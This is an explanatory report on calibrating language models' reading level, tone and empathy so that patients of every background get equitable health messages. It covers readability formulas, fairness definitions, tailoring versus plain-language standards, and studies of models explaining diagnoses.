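# Calibrating language models for equitable patient communication

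## What equitable patient communication asks of a language model

Equitable patient communication means respectfully giving people health information they can understand and act on, whatever their schooling, age, income or background. Doctors, nurses and leaflet writers have worked at this for decades, and large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) now do part of the writing. A model can explain the same blood test in the vocabulary of a medical journal or a newspaper, and in a cool or kind tone. Which version a patient gets may depend on small cues about who is asking. Calibration means setting a target for the answers and adjusting the model until every group of patients gets answers that meet it.

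### Where models already write to patients

Some of this writing passes through a clinician first. Many patients have a portal, a website or app where they read test results and write to their care team, and a model can draft the reply for a doctor or nurse to edit and send. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 19% of physicians had this kind of drafting in their practice, up from 9% in 2024. The figure for drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes rose from 20% to 30%, but progress notes are mostly for other clinicians, so the share that reaches patients is smaller. Figures from outside the United States are less specific. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, a survey of 1,004 British general practitioners, found that 52% used generative AI in their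 practice and about half of those used it to write letters, which can include letters to other doctors.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were also longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves.

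More recent deployments are larger. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses a tool from the medical-records company Epic that drafts a plain-language note when a clinician reviews a lab or imaging result. The tool has helped write over 55,000 messages, and patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results when the clinician had started from a draft. Patients may have understood more, but clinicians may also have chosen to start from a draft in simpler cases, or some confused patients may not have written back. The announcement doesn't break down the results by patient group, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

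Other tools deal with the patient directly. TechTarget describes Ask Emmie, an assistant inside Epic's portal that answers patients' health questions. At Vanderbilt Health, in Tennessee, an assistant introduced in April 2026 asks the patient a few questions and drafts their message to the care team. The patient can edit or discard the draft.

The general chatbot is by far the largest channel, and no clinician sees its answers before the patient does. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about health and that over 40 million people asked about it every day. In July, *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave OpenAI's count as more than 300 million people a week. That same month, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records to the chatbot (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*,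 2026).

Surveys show what people want from chatbots when they have health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons; 22% of all adults used them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. A March poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, helps explain why people ask about lab results. Among people who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that their results had arrived before they could discuss them with anyone. In the same poll, 13% of all adults had put personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool. Only 58% of those who asked about their physical health later followed up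 with a doctor, so a large minority got their last explanation from the chatbot.

Who these users are matters for equity, and the surveys differ somewhat. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, against 23% of people with a high-school education or less. A June poll from KFF (2026), which counted only people using AI for health at least monthly (29% of adults, up from 17% two years before), found much less variation, with about three in ten across education and income groups. The difference may be due to the question asked, since "ever, for any of these reasons" includes occasional users and "at least monthly" does not. Either way, less affluent users have more at stake in the answers they get. Among AI health users in households earning under $40,000, a third told KFF that a major reason for turning to AI was that they couldn't afford to see a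 provider.

### Health literacy and the sixth-grade advice

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* that people with higher health literacy are more likely to look after their health, use health services and manage a chronic disease well. Health literacy differs from intelligence and general education, and it can change. An engineer who reads contracts for a living may not know what "ejection fraction" means, and will read less well than usual on the day of a cancer diagnosis.

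The case for plain language is that making text easier to read is quicker than raising a whole population's health literacy. A 1989 study by Meade, Byrd and Lee, cited in *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives some direct support for plain language. It found that patients understood material on smoking better when it was written at a lower reading level.

The US National Institutes of Health, the Department of Health and Human Services and the American Medical Association all advise writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade level, the reading level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old. Readability formulas assign the grade, usually by converting measures such as sentence length and syllables per word into a US school year. In the studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed, however, researchers' targets ranged from fifth to eighth grade.

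Human writers have mostly missed the target reading level. Krenn and colleagues report averages between eighth and fifteenth grade (well into university) across medical fields, with no improvement between 2001 and 2022. Austria, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Patient Education*, note that AI-written patient materials also frequently come out at tenth grade or above. A model that writes at tenth grade therefore isn't obviously worse than the leaflet it replaces, but it excludes the same readers, and in many more conversations.

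A grade level is also only a stand-in for understanding. "Your test was positive" counts as plain English by any formula, but a worried reader can mistake it for good news. A low grade doesn't make a text fit a patient's life, either. Austria and colleagues give the example of an older adult with hypertension and type 2 diabetes who has trouble getting to a pharmacy and paying for the medicines. Telling this patient in very short words to collect a prescription today is readable but not much use. Readability formulas would also miss a model's assumptions about how patients talk and what they believe about health. Austria and colleagues say a model's answers may carry such assumptions because the text used to train most general models overrepresents White, English-speaking and formally educated people.

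### Complexity, tone and empathy

Complexity is how hard a text is to read. It depends on how long the sentences are, how rare the words are, how many terms go unexplained and how many ideas arrive at once. "Your HbA1c is indicative of suboptimal glycemic control" and "your blood sugar has been too high over the past few months" report much the same finding, and the second is easier to read. But simplifying medical text can remove useful details. Here, the second version omits the name of the test, which the patient may need at the next appointment.

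Tone is how formal or chatty, blunt or gentle, calm or alarmed a text sounds. It can vary independently of complexity. "Call the clinic today" and "you might want to give the clinic a call at some point" are both easy to read, but a patient with a dangerous potassium level needs the first. Tone therefore carries medical information, mainly about urgency, and a model that is gentler with some patients than with others may be giving them different information.

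Empathy is harder to define. One review cited by Yao and colleagues counted 43 definitions. Yao and colleagues divide empathy into the usual two kinds, which later show quite different patterns in models' answers.

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels by working out or imagining how things look to them. In a text, it appears as an accurate acknowledgment of those feelings, such as "I know you are sad and this is hard for you."

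Psychologists define affective empathy as sharing another person's emotion after observing or imagining it, while remaining aware that the emotion began with the other person. An example is "I feel sad for you and am here with you."

For a language model, both terms describe the text, and calibration does not depend on whether the model feels anything. The distinction still matters in practice. A sentence of cognitive empathy is a claim about the patient, and it can be wrong. For example, some patients are relieved rather than sad to get a diagnosis, because it gives their illness a name. With affective empathy, the claim is about the writer. In a portal message, "I" is the clinician who signs it, who may or may not feel the emotion expressed. In a chatbot's answer, it is less clear that "I" refers to anyone.

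### What calibration means

Calibrating a model's communication means adjusting the complexity, tone and empathy of its answers until they meet a stated target for every patient group. This is like adjusting a kitchen scale until it reads a known weight correctly, except that someone has to choose the target.

For complexity this can be written down. Let *m* be the average grade level of the answers that one group of patients receives, *t* the target for that group and *d* the tolerance, the distance from the target that one is willing to accept. The model is calibrated for reading level when

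|*m* − *t*| ≤ *d*

holds for each group separately. Suppose the target is sixth grade for everyone, with a tolerance of one grade. If answers to younger patients average grade 4 and answers to older patients average grade 8, the overall average (with equal numbers in each group) is a perfect 6, and the model fails for both groups. If both groups get answers at grade 11 there is no gap between them at all, and the model still fails. Equal treatment and adequate treatment are separate requirements, and a check on only one of them will miss failures of the other. Even a group average within tolerance can conceal individual answers that are far too hard, so the spread within each group needs watching too.

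Machine-learning researchers more often use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model has good confidence calibration if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% chance of being correct are correct. This property is valuable in medicine, but a model that has it could still write to every patient in the technical language cardiologists use with each other.

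The call for calibration in the sense that concerns patients comes from *The Biased Oracle*, published in November 2025. Yao and colleagues had two models of that time explain diagnoses to imaginary patients, found the explanations too complex and their warmth uneven, and concluded that the results "underscore the need for systematic calibration". Of their four suggestions for future work, one is to bring complexity into line with public health standards. The other three concern measurement, and are to improve the readability measures, use a wider range of models as raters and have more people rate the answers. They did not explain how to change a model's answers or how to tell whether the change has done patients any good.

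### The task in order

A hospital that wants a language model to draft notes on test results would first have to set targets for the writing. Sixth grade is the obvious candidate for reading level, but there is no equivalent number for tone or empathy. The hospital also has to decide whether to use one plain-language level for everyone (a uniform standard) or adapt the text to each reader (tailoring), and people disagree about which is right. It has to choose before it can judge the notes, because a harder note for a patient with a degree is an error under a uniform standard but may be intended under tailoring.

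Next, the hospital needs to measure the answers. A formula can measure reading level, within limits. Tone and empathy require judgment, and for tens of thousands of messages this often comes from a model judge, a second language model that scores the answers against a written rubric. Its scores need checking against human scores.

Once the hospital has a target and a measure, it can test for gaps. The standard method is a paired audit, in which the hospital sends the model the same medical question in versions that differ only in a cue about the patient, such as age, education or phrasing, and compares the answers. Phrasing deserves particular attention because patients seldom state their education. They write "my sugar is high" or "my fasting glucose is elevated", and the choice of words hints at how familiar they are with medical language. The hint is often wrong, since a patient may have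 copied the second phrase from a lab report.

The model's answers can then be adjusted by changing its instructions, rewriting its drafts or training it further. The main risk is that an answer becomes easy to read but leaves out something the patient needs, such as a warning sign that means they should go to an emergency room. This underinformative simplification is an equity problem as much as a safety problem if the patients who get the simplest text also get the least information.

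The hospital must also decide whether to give the model a profile of the patient's education, existing knowledge or preferences. A profile lets the model tailor its answers, but it also gives the model the cues that an audit may have shown to cause unequal answers. With a chatbot, the user partly decides what the model is told, and connected medical records give it more information about the patient.

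Last, the hospital has to check that the result holds. A note that scores well on every measure may still confuse its readers, and only they can reveal whether it does. The vendor will also replace the model, perhaps within months, with one that answers the same instructions differently, so the hospital can't assume that earlier measurements still apply.

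## Deciding what should be equal between patients

Two patients at a hospital have the same blood test result, an HbA1c of 8.1%, which means their blood sugar has been too high for some months. One left school at sixteen and the other teaches chemistry. The hospital could send both the same note, or two notes that give the same facts in different words, or whatever leaves both knowing the same things, even if one note has to be twice as long. Each of these is a reasonable way to treat the two patients equally.

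### Three versions of equality

The same wording for everyone corresponds to what fairness researchers call demographic parity, which requires some feature of a model's output to have the same distribution in every group. If *L* is the grade level of an answer and *G* is the patient's group, parity between groups *a* and *b* means that

P(*L* ≤ *x* | *G* = *a*) = P(*L* ≤ *x* | *G* = *b*) for every grade *x*.

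Parity means that the same share of each group gets text at or below any given reading grade. Sending the same standard note to every patient with a raised HbA1c meets this automatically. Parity is harder to interpret for a chatbot, because people ask it different things. If older patients ask more often about heart failure and younger ones about sore throats, the answers will differ in difficulty even when the model ignores age. Like any group measure, parity can hold on average while a model treats individuals or smaller subgroups arbitrarily, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) points out.

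The same medical content in different wording is a condition on single answers. It borrows from counterfactual fairness, an idea that the 2019 paper credits to Kusner and colleagues, under which a sensitive attribute such as race or sex must not cause a change in a model's prediction. For patient communication, let *q* be a question and let *C* stand for the medical content of an answer, meaning its facts, warnings and next steps. Counterfactual sameness then requires that

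*C*(answer to *q* for a patient in *a*) = *C*(answer to *q* for the same patient in *b*).

The words may change with the patient, but the warning about low blood sugar has to be there in both versions.

The same understanding in the end is an equal-outcomes condition. If *U* is the share of the important points that a patient understands after reading, it requires that

average *U* in group *a* = average *U* in group *b*.

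Equal understanding comes closest to the reason for writing to patients. It also takes the most work to check, because someone has to ask readers what they understood. As with reading level, closing the gap between groups isn't enough. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on models that write radiology reports, notes that a model that is weak for every group can look fair but have little clinical use. A target of equal understanding therefore also needs a minimum, such as every group understanding at least 80% of the important points.

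The conditions conflict when readers differ. Suppose the hospital sends both patients the same note, written at a tenth-grade reading level. Parity and counterfactual sameness both hold, but the patient who left school early probably understands less of it. Simplifying only that patient's note may even out the understanding, but it breaks parity of reading level. The chemistry teacher also knows what hemoglobin is, while the other patient may need two extra sentences about it to make sense of the number, and adding them means the two notes no longer have quite the same content. All three conditions can hold together only when one text works for everybody, and the argument for a uniform standard is that plain language comes close to being that text.

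### The case for one plain standard

*Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* (Coleman, 2020) describes health literacy universal precautions, in which staff assume that any patient may misunderstand, whatever their education, social position or reading skill, and use the same level of plain language with all of them. Hospital staff apply the same reasoning when they wear gloves around every patient's blood because they can't tell by looking who carries an infection.

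Much of the argument depends on how easily patients' needs go unnoticed. Coleman notes that patients may go to great lengths to hide that they haven't understood, and that health professionals are poor at noticing. *How doctors make themselves understood in primary care consultations* (Byrne, Whitaker and Black, 2021) cites earlier research that found doctors routinely overestimate both their patients' health literacy and their own skill at explaining. A model that receives only a typed question has fewer clues than a doctor who can see the patient's face.

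Need also changes from one day to the next. By Coleman's figures, about 36% of US adults have limited health literacy, and everyone else is at risk of it whenever they are sick, scared, short of sleep or hurt, which must include many of the people opening a test result. Need also varies by topic. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 Americans with no medical training and found that 83% were familiar with depression and 6% with nephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys. A hospital that had labeled these people "high literacy" or "low literacy" would have been wrong about many of them once the topic changed, and a screening questionnaire would not have helped much.

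When whoever is explaining chooses how plainly to speak, the patients who most need plain language can also be less likely to get it. Byrne and colleagues scored videos of 80 consultations by ten English general practitioners. The doctors used plain language in 43 of 57 consultations (75.4%) in the least deprived areas, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) in more deprived ones. Good tailoring would produce the opposite pattern, because low health literacy is more common where people are poorer. However, the study included only ten doctors and one researcher did nearly all the scoring, so the gap may reflect the habits of a few individuals.

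Some documents leave little room to tailor the wording to each patient, since everyone signs the same form. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (2024) applies the universal-precaution approach to consent forms. Most of these forms require more than a tenth-grade reading level, while about half of US adults read at an eighth-grade level.

Another argument against tailoring is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A chemistry teacher who gets a note written at a sixth-grade level loses perhaps half a minute, but a weaker reader who gets a note meant for the teacher may miss the line about when to call the clinic. If the hospital often can't tell which reader it has, it should prefer the mistake that does less harm. People who favor tailoring can reply that the stronger reader's loss isn't always so small.

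A language model could probably follow a plain-language instruction more consistently than ten busy doctors, but wording is only part of universal precautions. Coleman also recommends limiting the message to one to three things the patient needs to know, and asking patients to explain the plan back in their own words. This last step, which clinicians call teach-back, would catch mistakes that a hospital would miss if it adopted only the plain wording. The doctors in Byrne and colleagues' videos used it in 3 of the 80 consultations. Teach-back isn't possible in a portal note, though a chatbot could ask patients to do it.

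### The case for tailoring

Patients differ in what they need to know as well as in reading ability. Chan and colleagues give the example of a newly diagnosed patient who needs basic explanations of the terms and the disease, and a more experienced one who wants to know about treatments. A short note that explains the terms has nothing new for the experienced patient, but a note that covers everything is long and therefore hard for weak readers.

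The main evidence on reading level comes from *Precision communication* (Schillinger, Duran and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed 237,126 secure messages between about 1,100 primary care doctors and 4,331 patients with diabetes at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. (Kurtzman, in the university's press release, *AI Points the Way to Better Doctor-Patient Communication*, puts the number at over 250,000.) Experts rated the messages of 512 patients for how well the writer seemed to handle written English and health information. The team trained a classifier to reproduce those ratings from nine features of the text, then used it to sort all the patients into low and high health literacy. They trained a similar classifier on ratings of how easily a struggling reader could follow doctors' messages, and used it to sort each doctor's messages to each patient into low or high complexity. The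 patient classifier agreed with its experts fairly well (0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the doctor classifier less so (0.75). "Health literacy" in this study is therefore judged from how a patient writes, which is much the same evidence that a chatbot has.

Mismatches were common. Some 53% of patients with low health literacy had a doctor who wrote to them in complex language, and 44% of those with high health literacy had a doctor who wrote simply. A survey had also asked patients how often, over the past year, their doctors explained things in a way they could understand. The researchers counted "never" and "sometimes" as poor understanding, which applied to 13.7% of low-literacy patients and 9.5% of high-literacy ones. Among low-literacy patients, having a doctor who used complex language was associated with higher odds of poor understanding (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence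 interval 1.00 to 1.91). Among high-literacy patients, having a doctor who used simple language made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.12, 0.86 to 1.46).

Schillinger and colleagues then examined each doctor's habits across patients, using the 420 doctors who had at least two patients at each literacy level. They described each doctor by four proportions: how often the doctor used simple language with low-literacy patients, simple with high-literacy patients, complex with low-literacy patients, and complex with high-literacy patients. A doctor who always writes simply scores (1, 1, 0, 0), the ideal of universal precautions. A doctor who always matches the patient's literacy level scores (1, 0, 0, 1), the ideal of tailoring. Real doctors fall between these ideals, so the researchers calculated each doctor's straight-line distance from both. For example, a doctor at (0.83, 0.70, 0.17, 0.30)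 is 0.49 from universal precautions and 1.02 from tailoring.

The odds of poor understanding were 19% higher for each unit of distance from the tailoring ideal (odds ratio 1.19, 1.04 to 1.37). Distance from universal precautions was not clearly related to understanding (0.93, 0.81 to 1.06). With the doctors who came closest to tailoring, low-literacy patients who got simple language reported good understanding about as often as high-literacy patients who got complex language.

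Both ideals treat low-literacy patients the same way. They differ only for high-literacy patients, for whom the study found no clear harm from simple language. The apparent advantage of tailoring may therefore come from something else about doctors who tailor. Schillinger and colleagues think that tailoring depends on reading patients' messages attentively, and they list the doctor's experience and the length of the relationship among the possible explanations. A language model instructed to write at a twelfth-grade level for some patients would copy these doctors' wording but might miss whatever else helped their patients.

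Another limitation is that patients rated their doctors' explanations in a 2005–2006 survey, before the doctors wrote most of these messages, which date from 2006 to 2015. The study is also observational, and the researchers say it can't establish cause. Non-White patients and those with less education reported poorer understanding even after adjustment for the doctor's approach, which suggests that matching language alone would not have made understanding equal.

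A small randomized trial that Schillinger and colleagues cite gives better evidence of cause, though on a narrower point. When doctors used patients' own words for sexual and excretory matters, patients rated rapport and comfort higher and were more inclined to follow the treatment. Schillinger and colleagues describe no results for patients' understanding.

Printed health materials have a longer record of testing. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), a meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues, pooled 57 studies with 58,454 participants and found that tailoring had an average effect on health behavior of *r* = 0.074. Converting this correlation to a difference between two equal groups gives

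*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations.

At that size, the average person with tailored material does better than about 56% of the people without it, compared with 50% if tailoring had no effect. The effect is small but could be worthwhile if tailoring costs almost nothing, as it may with a language model. However, the outcome measured was behavior, and someone can fully understand a leaflet about smoking and still smoke. The effect also varied with the theories of behavior behind the materials and with whether the writers took demographics or past behavior into account, so "tailoring" here covers much more than reading level.

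The results with language models are more encouraging but not much easier to interpret. Chan and colleagues had 50 readers each read six summaries of medical research. Three were plain-language summaries by the research reviews' own authors or editors. For the other three, readers asked a chatbot at least three questions, and a model then wrote a summary tailored to those questions. Readers understood the personalized summaries better. However, they had just discussed the research with a chatbot, and they always read the expert-written set first, so the conversation or practice could explain some of the gain. The researchers found no steady improvement within either set, which is some evidence against a practice effect. They also found that personalization could increase the risk of invented facts and of reinforcing a reader's existing biases.

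Another objection to using plain language with everyone is that it can patronize. Linguists call adjusting speech to a listener "accommodation", and adjusting it more than the listener needs "over-accommodation". Rothermich, Baker-Iyore and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Provider Communication and Health Disparities*, cite earlier research in which oversimplified speech or an exaggerated tone came across as condescending or infantilizing, particularly to people who spoke English well as a second language. "Elderspeak", the simplified speech that some younger people use with older adults, is a familiar example. In their own experiment, 36 trainee physician assistants interviewed two simulated patients, one with limited English and one fluent, both voiced by the same actor. The trainees spoke more slowly and used more common words with the less fluent patient. The experiment did not measure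 whether this helped patients understand, so it can't show how much simplification is helpful and how much is condescending.

The worry about condescension applies to tailoring notes at least as much as to giving everyone a plain one. A plain note that everybody gets implies nothing about the person reading it. If the hospital simplifies a note because the patient is old or made spelling mistakes, it is guessing about that patient, who can find out by comparing the note with a neighbor's. Plain words also don't have to sound childish, since one adult would say "Your blood sugar has been too high" to another.

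### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the hospital's mistakes. Suppose that a reader understands 90% of any text at or below their own grade level, and 8 percentage points less for each grade above it. For a text at grade *g* and a reader at grade *r*, understanding in percent is

*U* = 90 − 8 × max(0, *g* − *r*).

The hospital has some patients who read at grade 6 and some who read at grade 12.

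| What the hospital sends | Grade-6 readers | Grade-12 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-10 text to everyone | 58% | 90% |
| Grade-6 text to everyone | 90% | 90% |
| Tailored text, with one in five grade-6 readers getting grade-12 text by mistake | 80.4% on average | 90% |

Grade-10 text is four grades too hard for the grade-6 readers, which lowers their comprehension by 32 percentage points. With tailoring, one fifth of these readers get text that is six grades too hard and understand 42% of it, while the rest understand 90%. The group average is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 42 = 80.4%.

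Here, tailoring can at best match sending everyone grade-6 text, and any mistake makes it worse. On average, it still beats sending everyone grade-10 text unless the hospital misjudges more than two-thirds of the grade-6 readers. But the average doesn't show the harm to misjudged readers, who understand 42%, less than the 58% they would have understood if the hospital had sent everyone grade-10 text.

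However, the assumptions favor plain text because the formula counts how much of a text a reader understands but not how much the text contains. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical answers, tests for underinformative simplification by checking whether an answer keeps the mechanisms, thresholds, timelines and risks that a patient needs to make a judgment. *Optimising the European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in cancer prevention messages. People are more likely to recall short messages and need less effort to read them, which may help those with low health literacy most, but the missing detail can cause confusion.

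Suppose the grade-6 text contains only 80% of the points in the grade-12 text. A reader who understands 90% of it gets 72% of the points, so giving everyone the grade-6 text leaves both groups at 72%. Tailoring with the same mistakes gives grade-12 readers 90% and grade-6 readers 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 42 = 66%. If the groups are the same size, tailoring now gives a better overall average (78% against 72%), but grade-6 readers are worse off and 24 percentage points behind. A hospital would therefore tailor if it cared most about the average, but not if it cared most about its weakest readers.

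A prompt can prevent this loss of content by requiring the same content for every patient and letting only the wording vary. But Schillinger and colleagues suggest that patients with high health literacy may expect more detailed explanations, and the chemistry teacher might like the laboratory's reference range and the name of the test. The hospital can supply these without guessing who wants them by putting the plain version first for everyone and the detail underneath for anyone who reads on. This makes the note longer, and the plain version must still contain every warning.

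### When the same answer is the wrong one

Some patients need different facts. For example, two people might ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, and one might mention that she is thirty weeks pregnant. She should avoid it unless her doctor advises otherwise, and the other person can probably take it. A model that told both of them they could take it would meet the counterfactual sameness condition as written above, but it would put the pregnancy at risk.

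*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) includes a rubric for comparing answers to two versions of a question that differ in a detail about the patient. Raters first decide whether the ideal answer should differ between the versions, then whether the actual answers differ, and finally whether the pair shows bias. If the change in the patient does not affect the ideal answer, a difference between the actual answers may be a sign of bias. If it does, the bias may lie in failing to give each patient a suitable answer.

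Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should. Fairness research had mostly neglected this ability. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 took identical treatment as the ideal. They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Equal treatment is correct in half of the questions, and different treatment in the other half. For example, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for an applicant who wears a hijab as a religious practice.

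They used two scores. Let *N* be the number of questions that call for different treatment, *A* the number of those on which the model picks the right group, and *W* the number of equal-treatment questions on which it singles out a group anyway. Then

difference awareness = *A* / *N*, and contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*).

A model that always treats groups identically scores zero for difference awareness. One that always singles out a group can score well on that measure but scores lower on contextual awareness.

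Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on popular older benchmarks, with scores of 0.95 or higher, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Debiasing prompts, which tell a model to be unbiased or to ignore protected characteristics, reduced difference awareness in nearly every case and turned some correct answers into wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented would answer, after a prompt to be fair, that neither sex was.

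A hospital might well add an instruction like that to stop its model from talking down to some patients, but the same instruction could conceivably make the model less likely to take a pregnancy into account. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because their questions are all multiple-choice and, as they acknowledge, the benchmarks leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reply from a separate team, argues that models often can recognize the relevant differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut. To answer in one step, a model must work out both whether a difference matters and what follows from it, and "treat them the same" is an easier answer to produce. Neuron activity provides some support for this explanation. The researchers identified neurons associated with equal treatment and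 with difference awareness in seven models. In six of those models, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the difference-awareness neurons in over 70% of scenarios when the model answered normally.

In their two-stage remedy, the model first states only whether group membership is relevant to the situation, then answers the question with that label in view. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten models on the four of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks that concern values rather than facts. The method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations, even though one competing method gave the model worked examples from the same benchmark. They also confirmed that debiasing prompts can still backfire with newer models. On questions about affirmative action in employment, asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes cut its difference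 awareness from 76.8% to 4.8%.

The two-stage method also leads models to single out groups when they should treat them equally. On the affirmative action questions, it raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness to 89.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. Accuracy fell because of the labeling step, in which the model labeled 96.7% of the questions as calling for different treatment when only half did. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct labels, accuracy rose to 85.9%. On two of the other benchmarks, though, correct labels made little difference to the final answers, and wrong labels sometimes worked just as well.

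For patient messages, this is a reason to have people do the labeling. Clinicians can write down in advance which facts about a patient should change the medical content of an answer, such as pregnancy, kidney disease or another medicine. The list should also include trouble paying for prescriptions, since it affects which advice is useful. Leaving school at sixteen should not change the medical content, although it might be a reason to explain more. The two patients with an HbA1c of 8.1% should then get the same facts about it, unless one of them is pregnant or has another condition on the list.

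## Measuring complexity and empathy

A hospital that targets a sixth-grade reading level needs a way to check whether a note meets it. Readability formulas, model judges, clinicians and patients often disagree about the same text, so the choice of measure can determine whether a model passes.

### What a readability formula counts

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that researchers who study plain-language summaries most often use the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

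grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have hypertension, which necessitates pharmacological intervention. | 7 | 1 | 21 | 22.5 |
| You have high blood pressure. You need to take medicine. | 10 | 2 | 13 | 1.7 |
| You have high blood pressure. You need to stop medicine. | 10 | 2 | 13 | 1.7 |
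| You have high blood pressure. | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The first text is one seven-word sentence averaging three syllables per word, so its grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 3 − 15.59 ≈ 22.5, which is beyond any school year. The second has five words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, so its grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1.3 − 15.59 ≈ 1.7. The third tells the patient to do the opposite of the second but gets the same grade, because "stop" and "take" both have one syllable. The last leaves out the treatment and gets the lowest grade of the four. Small changes matter a lot in texts this short. For example, replacing "medicine" with "medication" in the second text adds 1.2 grades.

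Other formulas use different counts, but none accounts for meaning. SMOG and Gunning Fog count words of three or more syllables, Coleman-Liau counts letters, and Dale-Chall checks words against a list of familiar ones.

*Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) proposes that these counts approximate surprisal. A word's surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a reader would have given to that word in that place. Long words tend to be rare, so counting syllables roughly estimates how often a text will surprise its reader. The estimate fails when a long word is familiar or a short one isn't. "Medication" has four syllables and "stent" has one, but more people know "medication". According to the paper, measures built on language models do better than the formulas because the models can estimate surprisal directly.

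A text's topic also affects its reading grade. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) derives this mathematically from a standard model in which each topic has its own typical vocabulary. A kidney clinic's notes may therefore score as harder to read than a travel clinic's, even if the kidney specialists explain things better.

Readability formulas match readers' opinions poorly. Cachola and colleagues compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation for Flesch-Kincaid was 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the best formula, Dale-Chall, reached 0.37. Five language models, told to rate the same summaries without using a formula, reached 0.45 to 0.56. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of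 the formulas put it at college level or above. This was probably because of terms like the name of the disease, which the summary explained as "a very serious lung disease".

Sixty summaries is a small sample, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 traditional measures and six model-based ones on five datasets. Four of the model-based measures consistently ranked highest, while the best traditional one had an average rank of 8.6.

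The usual readability formulas were also designed for English. *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions* (2026) applied them to English translations of Chinese answers, and treated the results as exploratory because a translation's grade may not reflect how hard the original is to read. A hospital that writes to patients in several languages can't use one formula to compare the difficulty of its messages across those languages.

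### Two models explaining diagnoses

Yao and colleagues, whose paper called for calibration, used formulas and judges on the same texts. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to act as a physician and write a short speech giving a patient a diagnosis. Each prompt stated the patient's age, sex, education and geographical group (European, African or Asian), along with the diagnosis and its outlook. There were ten combinations of age and disease: obesity at 8, 12, 30 and 60, pancreatic cancer at 50 and 75, Alzheimer's disease at 70 and 85, and chronic heart disease at 50 and 80. Adults could have a high-school education or less, a university degree or a medical degree, while the two children had only the lowest level. With three geographical groups and two sexes, this makes

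(2 × 1 + 8 × 3) × 3 × 2 = 156 prompts.

Each model answered every prompt once, which produced 312 speeches.

The speeches scored at roughly a ninth- to thirteenth-grade reading level across five readability formulas. Both models wrote harder text for patients with more education. By Flesch-Kincaid, Claude's average rose from grade 6.8 for patients with a high-school education or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. With a target of sixth grade and a tolerance of one grade, only Claude's speeches to the least educated group would pass. Tailoring text to a patient's education doesn't justify GPT's higher grade level for that group, which most needs easy text. The differences by education partly reflect age, because 12 of the 60 prompts in the lowest education group describe a child of 8 or 12. Reading levels varied little with sex or geographical group.

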